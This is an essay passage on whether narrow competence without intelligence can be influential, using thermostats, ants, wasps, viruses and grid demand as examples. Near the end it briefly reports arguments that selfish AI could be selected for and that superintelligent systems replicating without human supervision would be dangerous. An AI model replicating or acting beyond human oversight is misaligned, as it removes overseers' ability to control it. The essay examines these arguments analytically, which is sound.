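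The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Real animals don't meet these last two conditions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) shows that neither is necessary, though his proof requires agents that act at random to succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. He also reduces the range of goals the agent has to master. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove a similar result for agents that see only part of their environment, if someone can keep returning them to an earlier situation. Biologists do something a little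 like this when they repeatedly catch ants at a feeder and release them.

None of these extensions applies to the thermostat. We can give it different goals by turning the dial, but we can't tell it to warm the room to 22 °C, let it cool to 18 °C and then warm it again. Richens and colleagues also prove that the conclusion fails for agents that are good only at goals they can reach with their next action. Such an agent's choice might reveal that one action is more likely to work than another, but not whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The thermostat has an even narrower range of goals. Its behaviour alone wouldn't rule out a model, but we know from its mechanism that it doesn't contain one.

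An ant falls somewhere in between. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has many meanings. Richens and colleagues use it for something that predicts what will happen after an action, and exclude a mere record of the current situation. An ant's running sum is a record of where she is, but her method of updating it depends on the fact that a step east moves her east. This amounts to a very small predictive model, which fails if somebody picks her up and moves her. She pursues too few kinds of goal for the theorem to imply that she has anything more.

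Richens and colleagues present their result partly as a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. Their reply is a good one for systems that can do many different things over many steps. Brooks seems right about thermostats, though, because a thermostat can measure the temperature and so doesn't need to predict it.

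### The wasp that kept checking her burrow

People often conclude that an animal lacks intelligence if its behaviour doesn't change when circumstances do. The most famous example is the golden digger wasp, *Sphex*. She drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in alone to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was underground. When she came out, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect the burrow again. Fabre reported that he repeated this forty times with the same result.

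The story became a standard illustration of mindless routine and the source of the word "sphexish". But *The Road to Wanting*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also reports that when Fabre tried the trick on another colony of the same species, a wasp dragged the cricket into the burrow without first checking inside after two or three repetitions. The popular version came from an engineer's later retelling, which left this out. In *The Sphex Story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story's history and found that cognitive scientists kept repeating a much neater version than the observations support.

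The second colony makes it hard to treat rigidity as a trait of the whole species. But it doesn't show that the wasps which changed their behaviour understood the problem. They might have had an extra rule about skipping a step after repeated interruptions, as the If Anyone Builds It essay acknowledges. Or perhaps *Sphex* wasps are fairly flexible, and the first colony had a weakness in one unusual situation.

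Repeating the inspection may be sensible, because if something has moved the wasp's cricket, another insect could be near the burrow. This is speculation, but experimenters could test it by moving the cricket in ways that do or don't suggest an intruder. We would learn more about the wasp from a few trials each of several different tricks than from forty trials of the same one.

The same caution applies to the desert ant that runs away from her nest entrance. She looks as foolish as the wasp only because an experimenter has made a normally reliable guide misleading.

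Rigid rules can also be the better choice. A thermostat, for example, would gain little from reasoning about the heating. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes sphexishness as a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. He argues that a need to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning, while a need to act quickly and efficiently in a few environments favours local rules of thumb. A bond trader with the right instincts may do better than one who reasons about every trade, even though her instincts would fail her in another market. If this is right, an animal's rigidity is evidence that its competence is narrow, but not that it performs badly where it lives.

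### Credit for the design

Even people who accept that a thermostat's switching solves a problem may say that the intelligence belongs to the engineer, since the strip inside the thermostat only bends. The engineer worked out that this bending could control a heater and predicted that it would keep the room warm.

This objection is too broad if it applies to everything with a designer. Engineers at IBM built the chess computer Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov, but the If Anyone Builds It essay points out that they didn't search through the possible moves themselves. None of them could have beaten Kasparov, so they can't have supplied the moves. Similarly, though on a much smaller scale, the thermostat's engineer chose the rule without knowing what the weather would be on any particular day, and the thermostat determines when to run the heater. The objection seems convincing mainly because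 determining when to run a heater is so easy.

An ant finds its way back to the nest by keeping a running sum of its steps and directions. No engineer designed this method; it evolved because ants that found their way home helped to produce more offspring than ants that got lost, and natural selection has no foresight. If all the intelligence behind a behaviour must belong to the maker, then either the ant's navigation involves no intelligence or natural selection is intelligent. The same would be true of a person playing chess, since natural selection also produced human brains.

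Someone could argue that the credit for reaching a goal should go to whoever understood the problem, which is the engineer for the thermostat and nobody for the ant. This position is consistent, but it makes intelligence depend on understanding rather than on reaching goals. We would still have to decide whether a system understands anything, and knowing who made it doesn't help with that.

Natural selection is hard to place on the measures above. It has produced outcomes, such as eyes and compasses, that would be extraordinarily unlikely by chance, so its optimization power is enormous if we count such outcomes as its targets. It does very badly by Chollet's standard, because each improvement takes many generations and many deaths. It also can't adjust a design for conditions that haven't occurred. The If Anyone Builds It essay notes that feedback loops that kept an organism's ancestors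 alive can kill the organism in a new environment.

It is more useful to separate the work done before a system existed from the work it does itself. For a thermostat, the engineer did nearly all of it. Natural selection supplied the ant's compass and her way of keeping count, but she has to find and store the location of today's dead beetle herself. The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) argues in *Agency and Intentionality* that nature can't prepare organisms in advance for every situation, and that some organisms are instead feedback control systems that pursue goals, choose how to pursue them in the current situation, and check whether their actions are working. This limit on advance preparation is a reason to expect the ant to do more of the work herself.

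### Long tasks, wanting and kinds of agent

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks goals and ability are much more closely connected than the thermostat example suggests. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says a system "wants" an outcome, in the behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. This is close to having an endpoint goal, and he makes no claim about what the system feels. We wouldn't say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

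Soares argues that a long task in a complicated world involves surprises that nobody could list in advance. A system that changed its target at every surprise would never finish, so a system that can complete such tasks must keep returning to some target. He treats this persistence as a kind of wanting, and thinks it is almost a contradiction to imagine a system succeeding at long tasks without it.

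A thermostat can work for thirty years without wanting much of anything, but it spends those years on a series of very short tasks, so it isn't a counterexample. It does nothing in January to make February easier. A long task in Soares's sense has many steps that depend on one another, much like the deep goals of Richens and colleagues. An ant's foraging trip is closer to this, because her way home depends on the record she kept on the way out.

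Soares claims that ability implies wanting, and the thermostat shows that the converse is false. It returns to its target more persistently than most people do, but can't carry out even a short plan. But it can handle few obstacles, so by Soares's definition it wants a warm room only slightly. Similarly, Soares counts a chess program's ability to win however the opponent plays as a kind of wanting, though an ordinary chess program does nothing if someone tips over the board.

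This helps to explain why the connection seems so close to Soares. He measures wanting by the variety of obstacles a system can overcome, and breadth definitions measure intelligence in much the same way. But a system can pursue a target persistently even if it can deal with very few kinds of obstacle, as the thermostat does. Soares himself says his point feels almost like a tautology, and his definition of wanting nearly makes it one.

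He also claims that a system can be good at long tasks without wanting the outcome that shaped it. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, for example, but people invented birth control. So even where ability requires some goal, we can't tell from a system's success at a task which goal it has.

It remains unclear whether thermostats, ants and people differ only in degree. The If Anyone Builds It essay treats the move from reflexes to planning as gradual, arguing that if extra flexibility brought no benefit until it reached the human level, a mouse would have kept a brain that was as small as a spider's and used as little energy. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, describes a series of qualitatively distinct kinds of agent on the evolutionary line to humans. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the argument about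 brains shows that the benefits of flexibility can grow gradually, which is compatible with occasional changes in how the animal controls its behaviour.

By the description in Tomasello's other paper, a thermostat is a feedback system that makes no informed decisions about how to pursue its goal, since it has only one way to do so. A desert ant seems to have at least a simple version of each ingredient. Her stored vectors and remembered views both affect which way she goes, and she starts searching when her vector fails to bring her home.

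## Whether a system must be intelligent to be influential

A rockslide can be influential without being intelligent, but it has no goal. It is less clear whether a system that can reach only a few goals, such as an ant or a thermostat, can have large effects *by* reaching them.

One view is that a system with narrow competence can be very influential if it succeeds in just one or two kinds of encounter, as long as those encounters are frequent and each success makes some difference. Someone who holds this view can still think intelligence is useful. They could agree that ants change the world enormously, for example, and still think that equally numerous animals with human intelligence would change it more.

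### Encounters, success and effect

A simple product illustrates the claim. It is a simplification introduced here for illustration, not a formula from the literature:

influence ≈ number of encounters × success rate × effect of each success.

Suppose one system has a billion encounters and succeeds in 2 per cent of them, while a far more capable system has a hundred thousand encounters and succeeds in 90 per cent. The first succeeds 20 million times and the second 90,000 times. If every success has the same effect, the first system has about 222 times as much influence.

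Effects are often unequal. The second system would catch up if each of its successes mattered 222 times as much, and an intelligent system can look for the encounters that matter most. The product also leaves out the harm done by failures. The first system fails 980 million times, so if each failure undid 1/49 of a success, its total would be zero. A 2 per cent success rate is therefore enough only when failures do little harm. This is usually true of an ant colony, because a colony with hundreds of foragers loses little when one comes back with nothing.

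Counting successes can also exaggerate influence, because influence depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a hundred ants find the same dead beetle, most of them make no difference to whether it gets eaten.

### How many ants there are, and what they do

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) combines 489 studies and estimates that there are about 20 quadrillion (20 × 10¹⁵) ants, give or take 5 quadrillion. They contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals together and about a fifth as much as all humans.

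Schultheiss and colleagues estimated the number of ants on the ground from samples of leaf litter taken from measured areas. They worked out an average density for each type of habitat and multiplied it by the area that habitat covers, which gives about 3 quadrillion ants. The other 17 quadrillion in their total are ants in trees and workers that stay in the nest, for which there is less evidence.

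Fayle and Klimes (2022) calculate in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* that this is about 2.5 million ants per person. They call the estimate a great improvement on earlier ones, the first of which appeared in a children's book without any calculation. They also think it is probably too low, partly because researchers usually count ants in trees by spraying insecticide from the ground. At one site this method found 40 ants per square metre, while spraying at every level of the canopy found 806. But the estimate could be too high for land that people have altered if ecologists prefer to sample undisturbed places.

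A separate estimate of the ants' mass is close to the first. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) put the dry mass of all soil arthropods at about 200 million tonnes, about 10 per cent of it ants. If carbon is about half of dry mass, the ants contain roughly 10 million tonnes of carbon. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that mites and springtails make up about 95 per cent of the 10¹⁹ arthropods in the soil. These animals outnumber ants by several hundred to one, so numbers alone are a poor measure of influence.

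We get closer to measuring ants' influence by looking at what they do. Schultheiss and colleagues cite estimates that ants excavate up to 13 tons of soil per hectare each year and can increase locally available nutrients tenfold. The first figure isn't quite the difference ants make, because termites and earthworms might move some of that soil if the ants were absent. To measure the ants' influence, we would have to compare places with and without them, which invasions allow us to do.

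### The cost of invasive ants

More than 200 ant species have established populations outside their native ranges. *Economic costs of invasive alien ants worldwide* (Angulo et al., 2022) compiles the reported costs of 12 of them, which total US$51.93 billion. People had actually lost or spent only $10.95 billion of this. The rest was predicted, including some costs as far ahead as 2084 and some on Pacific islands that the ant in question hasn't yet reached.

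Spread over 1930 to 2021, the actual costs average $119 million a year. This is much less than the billions a year that people often quote, but it is probably still much too low. On average, about 78 per cent of the countries that a species had invaded reported no costs for it. *A Review of the Tawny Crazy Ant, Nylanderia fulva* puts the cost of red imported fire ants in Texas alone at $671 million a year. Angulo and colleagues advise readers to treat their figures as orders of magnitude.

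The harm comes from many small encounters. For example, Angulo and colleagues cite a 1995 source according to which ants sting more than 14 million people a year in the United States. Only about one in 70 of these people needs medical treatment, but that is still more than 200,000 people a year.

Some of the damage comes from behaviour that benefits the ants. Many invasive ants protect sap-sucking insects and feed on the sugary liquid they produce. These insects weaken crops and spread plant diseases. The ants benefit from having more of the insects, but not from the farmer's loss. Some species also chew through electrical wires, which sometimes causes fires that are very unlikely to benefit the ants.

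### From ants to lions

Invasive ants can also affect animals they never touch. In Kenya, native ants live in the hollow spines of whistling-thorn trees and swarm over elephants that try to eat them. Invasive big-headed ants kill these native ants but don't defend the trees. *Disruption of an ant-plant mutualism* (Kamaru, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) used experiments, tracking and records of kills, and found that the invasion has changed what lions eat.

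Without native ants to deter them, elephants eat more trees, five to seven times as many according to an earlier estimate cited in the Natural History Museum's account of the research. With fewer trees, lions have less cover from which to ambush zebras. There were about a third as many zebra kills in the invaded areas.

Kamaru's *Final Evaluation Report* (2022), an earlier report on the fieldwork, found more zebras in the invaded areas than elsewhere, which counts against the simpler explanation that zebras were scarce. It also found that tree biomass was over 40 per cent lower in the invaded areas.

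The researchers tested the elephants' role by fencing large herbivores out of some plots. In invaded areas without fences, visibility was almost three times greater. Invaded areas with fences kept much more cover, so the ants don't open up the landscape by themselves. This part of the study is fairly convincing. The comparison between invaded and uninvaded land is a little weaker because the ants' spread wasn't randomised, and the areas might have differed in other ways.

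The number of lions did not fall, probably because the lions switched to buffalo, which made up about 42 per cent of kills in the invaded area. So the ants strongly influenced which animals the lions killed, but apparently had little effect on their number. We can't work out an ant's influence from its behaviour alone, because other animals may amplify the effect, as the elephants did, or compensate for it, as the lions did.

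Big-headed ants clearly benefit from killing native ants and eating their young, but everything later in the chain looks like a side effect. Nothing in the research suggests that big-headed ants do better when lions catch fewer zebras, or that they would respond if lions caught more.

### Thermostats that switch on together

Thermostats have a similar effect on electricity grids. *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (Lee and Zhang, 2022) uses data from smart thermostat owners to study what happens when many homes heat up at the same time. Many owners let the temperature fall overnight, and their thermostats raise it again in the morning. The thermostats turn on before dawn by default, according to Cornell University's summary of the research, quoted in Belshaw's blog post *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats*. World Energy reports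 Lee and Zhang as saying that if hundreds of homes start heating at 6:00, demand peaks at 6:05. In a New York winter, that is about an hour before daylight, so solar power can't help meet it.

We can see why by imagining 1,000 homes like the heated room described earlier, where a 3,000-watt heater runs two thirds of the time on a day at 0 °C. If the heaters switch on and off independently, about 667 are on at any moment. The standard deviation is

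√(1,000 × 2/3 × 1/3) ≈ 15,

so the number will usually be within 30 of 667. Total demand therefore stays close to 2 megawatts, although each heater is always either fully on or fully off.

Now suppose that every owner sets the thermostat to 17 °C overnight and 20 °C from six in the morning. Each home needs 15 per cent less heat while it is at 17 °C, so demand falls to about 1.7 megawatts. At six, all 1,000 heaters come on and run continuously for about 50 minutes, and demand jumps to 3 megawatts. Each thermostat has done what its owner wanted, but the grid has to supply 50 per cent more power than if everyone had left the heating at 20 °C.

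Thermostats can also synchronize for other reasons. *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012) describes a group of thermostat-controlled appliances that together use a steady 60 megawatts. If a central signal turns them all off for ten minutes and then lets them return to normal, their demand rises above 100 megawatts and then swings up and down, because so many of the appliances are now at the same point in their cycles.

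The thermostats' influence on the grid depends on their timing as well as their number, and the simple product leaves timing out. A million thermostats that switch at random could be less of a problem for a power company than a smaller number that all switch at once.

It is uncertain how serious this problem will become. Rives (2022), writing for S&P Global, reports that about 40 per cent of US households have smart thermostats, but most of those that control gas heating affect the electricity peak only slightly. Zhang told Utility Dive that there would be a problem as electric heating spread, but that he wasn't claiming there was one already, because relatively few homes had heat pumps. The data came from owners of one brand who had volunteered to share them and who may not be typical.

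### Viruses and the first replicator

A virus has neither an ant's brain nor a thermostat's sensor, and outside a cell it does almost nothing. The Economist's *How viruses shape the world* describes viruses as packages of genetic material that use another organism's metabolism to reproduce. If "competence" applies to a virus at all, it means getting into a certain kind of cell and being copied there.

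Even so, viruses kill about a fifth of the ocean's single-celled plankton every day. They have also changed the evolution of other organisms. Between 8 and 25 per cent of the human genome seems to come from viruses, and mammals use a modified viral gene to form the placenta. The placenta is a side effect, since it does nothing for the virus the gene came from.

The Economist gives a rough estimate of 10³¹ virus particles in the world. Most of them must fail to infect a cell. If an infected cell releases 100 particles and the number of viruses stays about the same, on average only one of those particles infects another cell. A success rate of 1 per cent is enough because each particle takes so few resources to make.

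Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument about the first replicator, a molecule that made copies of itself. It may have been a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that can store information and help chemical reactions along. Natural selection can't begin until something is replicating, so it can't have produced the first replicator. Yudkowsky concludes that the molecule arose by accident and was probably terrible at copying itself. He still calls it the most important molecule in history because it could replicate at all, and thinks that anyone who praises its abilities has missed the point.

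He adds that the accident could have been very improbable in any one place, because there were many tide pools and it had to happen only once. If the chance in each trial is p and there are N independent trials, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent trial has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a billion trials give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and ten billion make it almost certain.

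When a system replicates, each success creates more opportunities to succeed. Suppose each copy leaves an average of 1.01 copies in the next generation. After 1,000 generations, one molecule has about 21,000 descendants, and after 2,000 it has over 400 million. If the average were 0.99, the line would almost certainly die out. A very small difference in competence can therefore have an enormous effect if it determines whether a population grows.

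It is less clear how much of this influence belongs to the first replicator. Some of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that replicators might have appeared and died out several times before one lasted, in which case the first may have changed nothing. And if another replicator would soon have appeared anyway, removing the successful one would only have delayed life and perhaps sent it down a different path. Yudkowsky's argument supports the claim that replication can be hugely influential without intelligence more strongly than the claim that one particular molecule was.

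### What narrow competence can't do

Humans are the main reason to think that intelligence matters for influence. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, point out that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of mammal mass, and that the fate of many wild species depends on human decisions. Humans aren't especially strong or fast, so Boudry and Friederich attribute this dominance to intelligence, particularly the collective intelligence of people who learn from one another.

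There are 2.5 million ants for every human, but humans have about five times the ants' total mass and have surely changed the planet more. However, our dominance seems much more recent than our brains. Individual intelligence may therefore have had only a modest influence until people had enough knowledge, tools and numbers to make use of it.

One weakness of narrow competence is that a successful rule can become harmful when conditions change. For example, a heating schedule that suits homes with gas can strain the electricity grid once those homes switch to heat pumps. The thermostat cannot detect this, so someone has to fix it, for instance by staggering when homes start heating.

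An opponent can also learn to defeat a system that always does the same thing. The Economist reports that smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, but vaccination has eliminated it. People worked out how to make a host immune before the virus arrived, and the virus had no way to counter this. But viruses mutate as they spread, so a population of them can adapt to a new defence even though no single virus learns anything. A population's ability to adapt can sometimes take the place of intelligence, but only if some members happen to have a useful mutation before the others all die.

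A narrow system's reach also depends on its makers or its history. Ants can't cross an ocean on their own, but Angulo and colleagues explain that people easily carry them around the world by accident because ants are small and nest in varied places. Thermostats affect the grid only because people manufactured millions of them and connected them to heaters. In both cases, an intelligent species brought the system into contact with most of what it affected. Viruses and the first replicator show that such help isn't always necessary, but it makes invasive ants a weaker example of influence without intelligence than they first appear.

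A narrow system can't choose a new goal for itself. Its designer can give it one, or natural selection can change its descendants. Boudry and Friederich note that engineers can make much larger changes than natural selection usually does because they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

Boudry and Friederich discuss this question in response to Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who has argued that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. They argue that people with foresight choose which systems to keep, much as breeders choose tame animals, so the systems that survive needn't be selfish. But they agree that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. Such systems would combine intelligence with the advantages of replication.

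### When people try to eradicate ants

Invasive ants are a test of these limits, because the people who try to eradicate them have foresight that the ants lack. That advantage does not guarantee success, as *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment* reports that about two thirds of eradication attempts have failed.

New Zealand eradicated the red imported fire ant, and Angulo and colleagues give this as the reason global databases contain no records of the ant there. The ant is still widespread in the United States. Worldwide, people have spent $1.57 billion dealing with established fire ants, compared with about $88 million keeping them out.

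These ants belong to the same species, so a difference in their intelligence can't explain the two outcomes, but the number of nests may. Suppose a team has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each nest, independently of the others. If there are ten nests, the team has about a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. If there are 1,000, the chance is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Real campaigns can return to an area and try again, but they still have to destroy every nest, because the ants can survive with only a few.

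The tawny crazy ant shows how quickly an invader can become difficult to eradicate. According to the review mentioned above, it was first reported as a pest near Houston in 2002 and later reached six southern states. People haven't eradicated it, though this isn't evidence that a particular eradication campaign failed.

Ants abandon food that harms them, which should make poisoned bait less effective. An ant can do this without understanding that anyone is trying to poison her colony, so a narrow response can sometimes defeat a much more intelligent opponent's plan.

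People may fail to eradicate ants two thirds of the time because they start too late, run out of money or have other things to do, so the failure rate doesn't show that intelligence gives them little advantage. Their ability to attempt eradication at all is better evidence of that advantage. They can notice an invasion, decide to end it, and try poison in one place and border inspections in another. Ants can't find out about an eradication programme and interfere with its funding.

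### Large effects and large-scale steering

The fences in Kenya come close to testing whether the ants steer the savannah towards greater visibility or only influence how open it is. When researchers fenced elephants out, the land the ants had invaded kept more of its cover, and the ants had no other way of clearing it. The ants steer towards food and nesting places, but not towards a more open savannah.

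The thermostats don't control the morning peak either, and giving each home a more sophisticated controller wouldn't necessarily reduce it. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (2026) reports 913 simulations of a rural electricity network, some of them with households that scheduled car charging and heat pumps to minimise their own costs. Because these households all responded to the same price, their demand was concentrated in the cheapest hours, which could strain the network more than no scheduling at all.

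Adding a grid fee that varied with the time of day mostly shifted peak demand to other times. The week's highest demand fell in the low-fee period in 99 of 104 weeks, compared with 53 without the fee. The peaks kept at least 89.8 per cent of their height. By contrast, a central controller that minimised peak demand removed all the overloads caused by demand.

The central controller did better because it targeted the peak, which didn't require broad intelligence. A narrowly competent system can therefore also steer outcomes on a large scale, if somebody gives it a suitable target, the measurements it needs and enough control. But somebody has to notice that the peak is a problem and choose it as the target. None of the home controllers could do this, however well they minimised their own bills.

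Ocean viruses are a harder case. The more common a species of plankton becomes, the more likely a virus specialised to attack it is to spread, which tends to cut that species back and make room for rarer ones. This looks like negative feedback on a huge scale, although no virus measures how common its host is. If any reliable return after a disturbance counts as steering, then viruses collectively steer the ocean towards diversity. But by the same standard, the marble in the bowl would also be steering, and the viruses have no set point that we could change to produce a different mixture of plankton.

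The elimination of smallpox is a much clearer example of large-scale steering. People chose it as a goal and then found a way to reach it. Their bodies hadn't evolved to maintain that outcome, and no one had built a device to do so.
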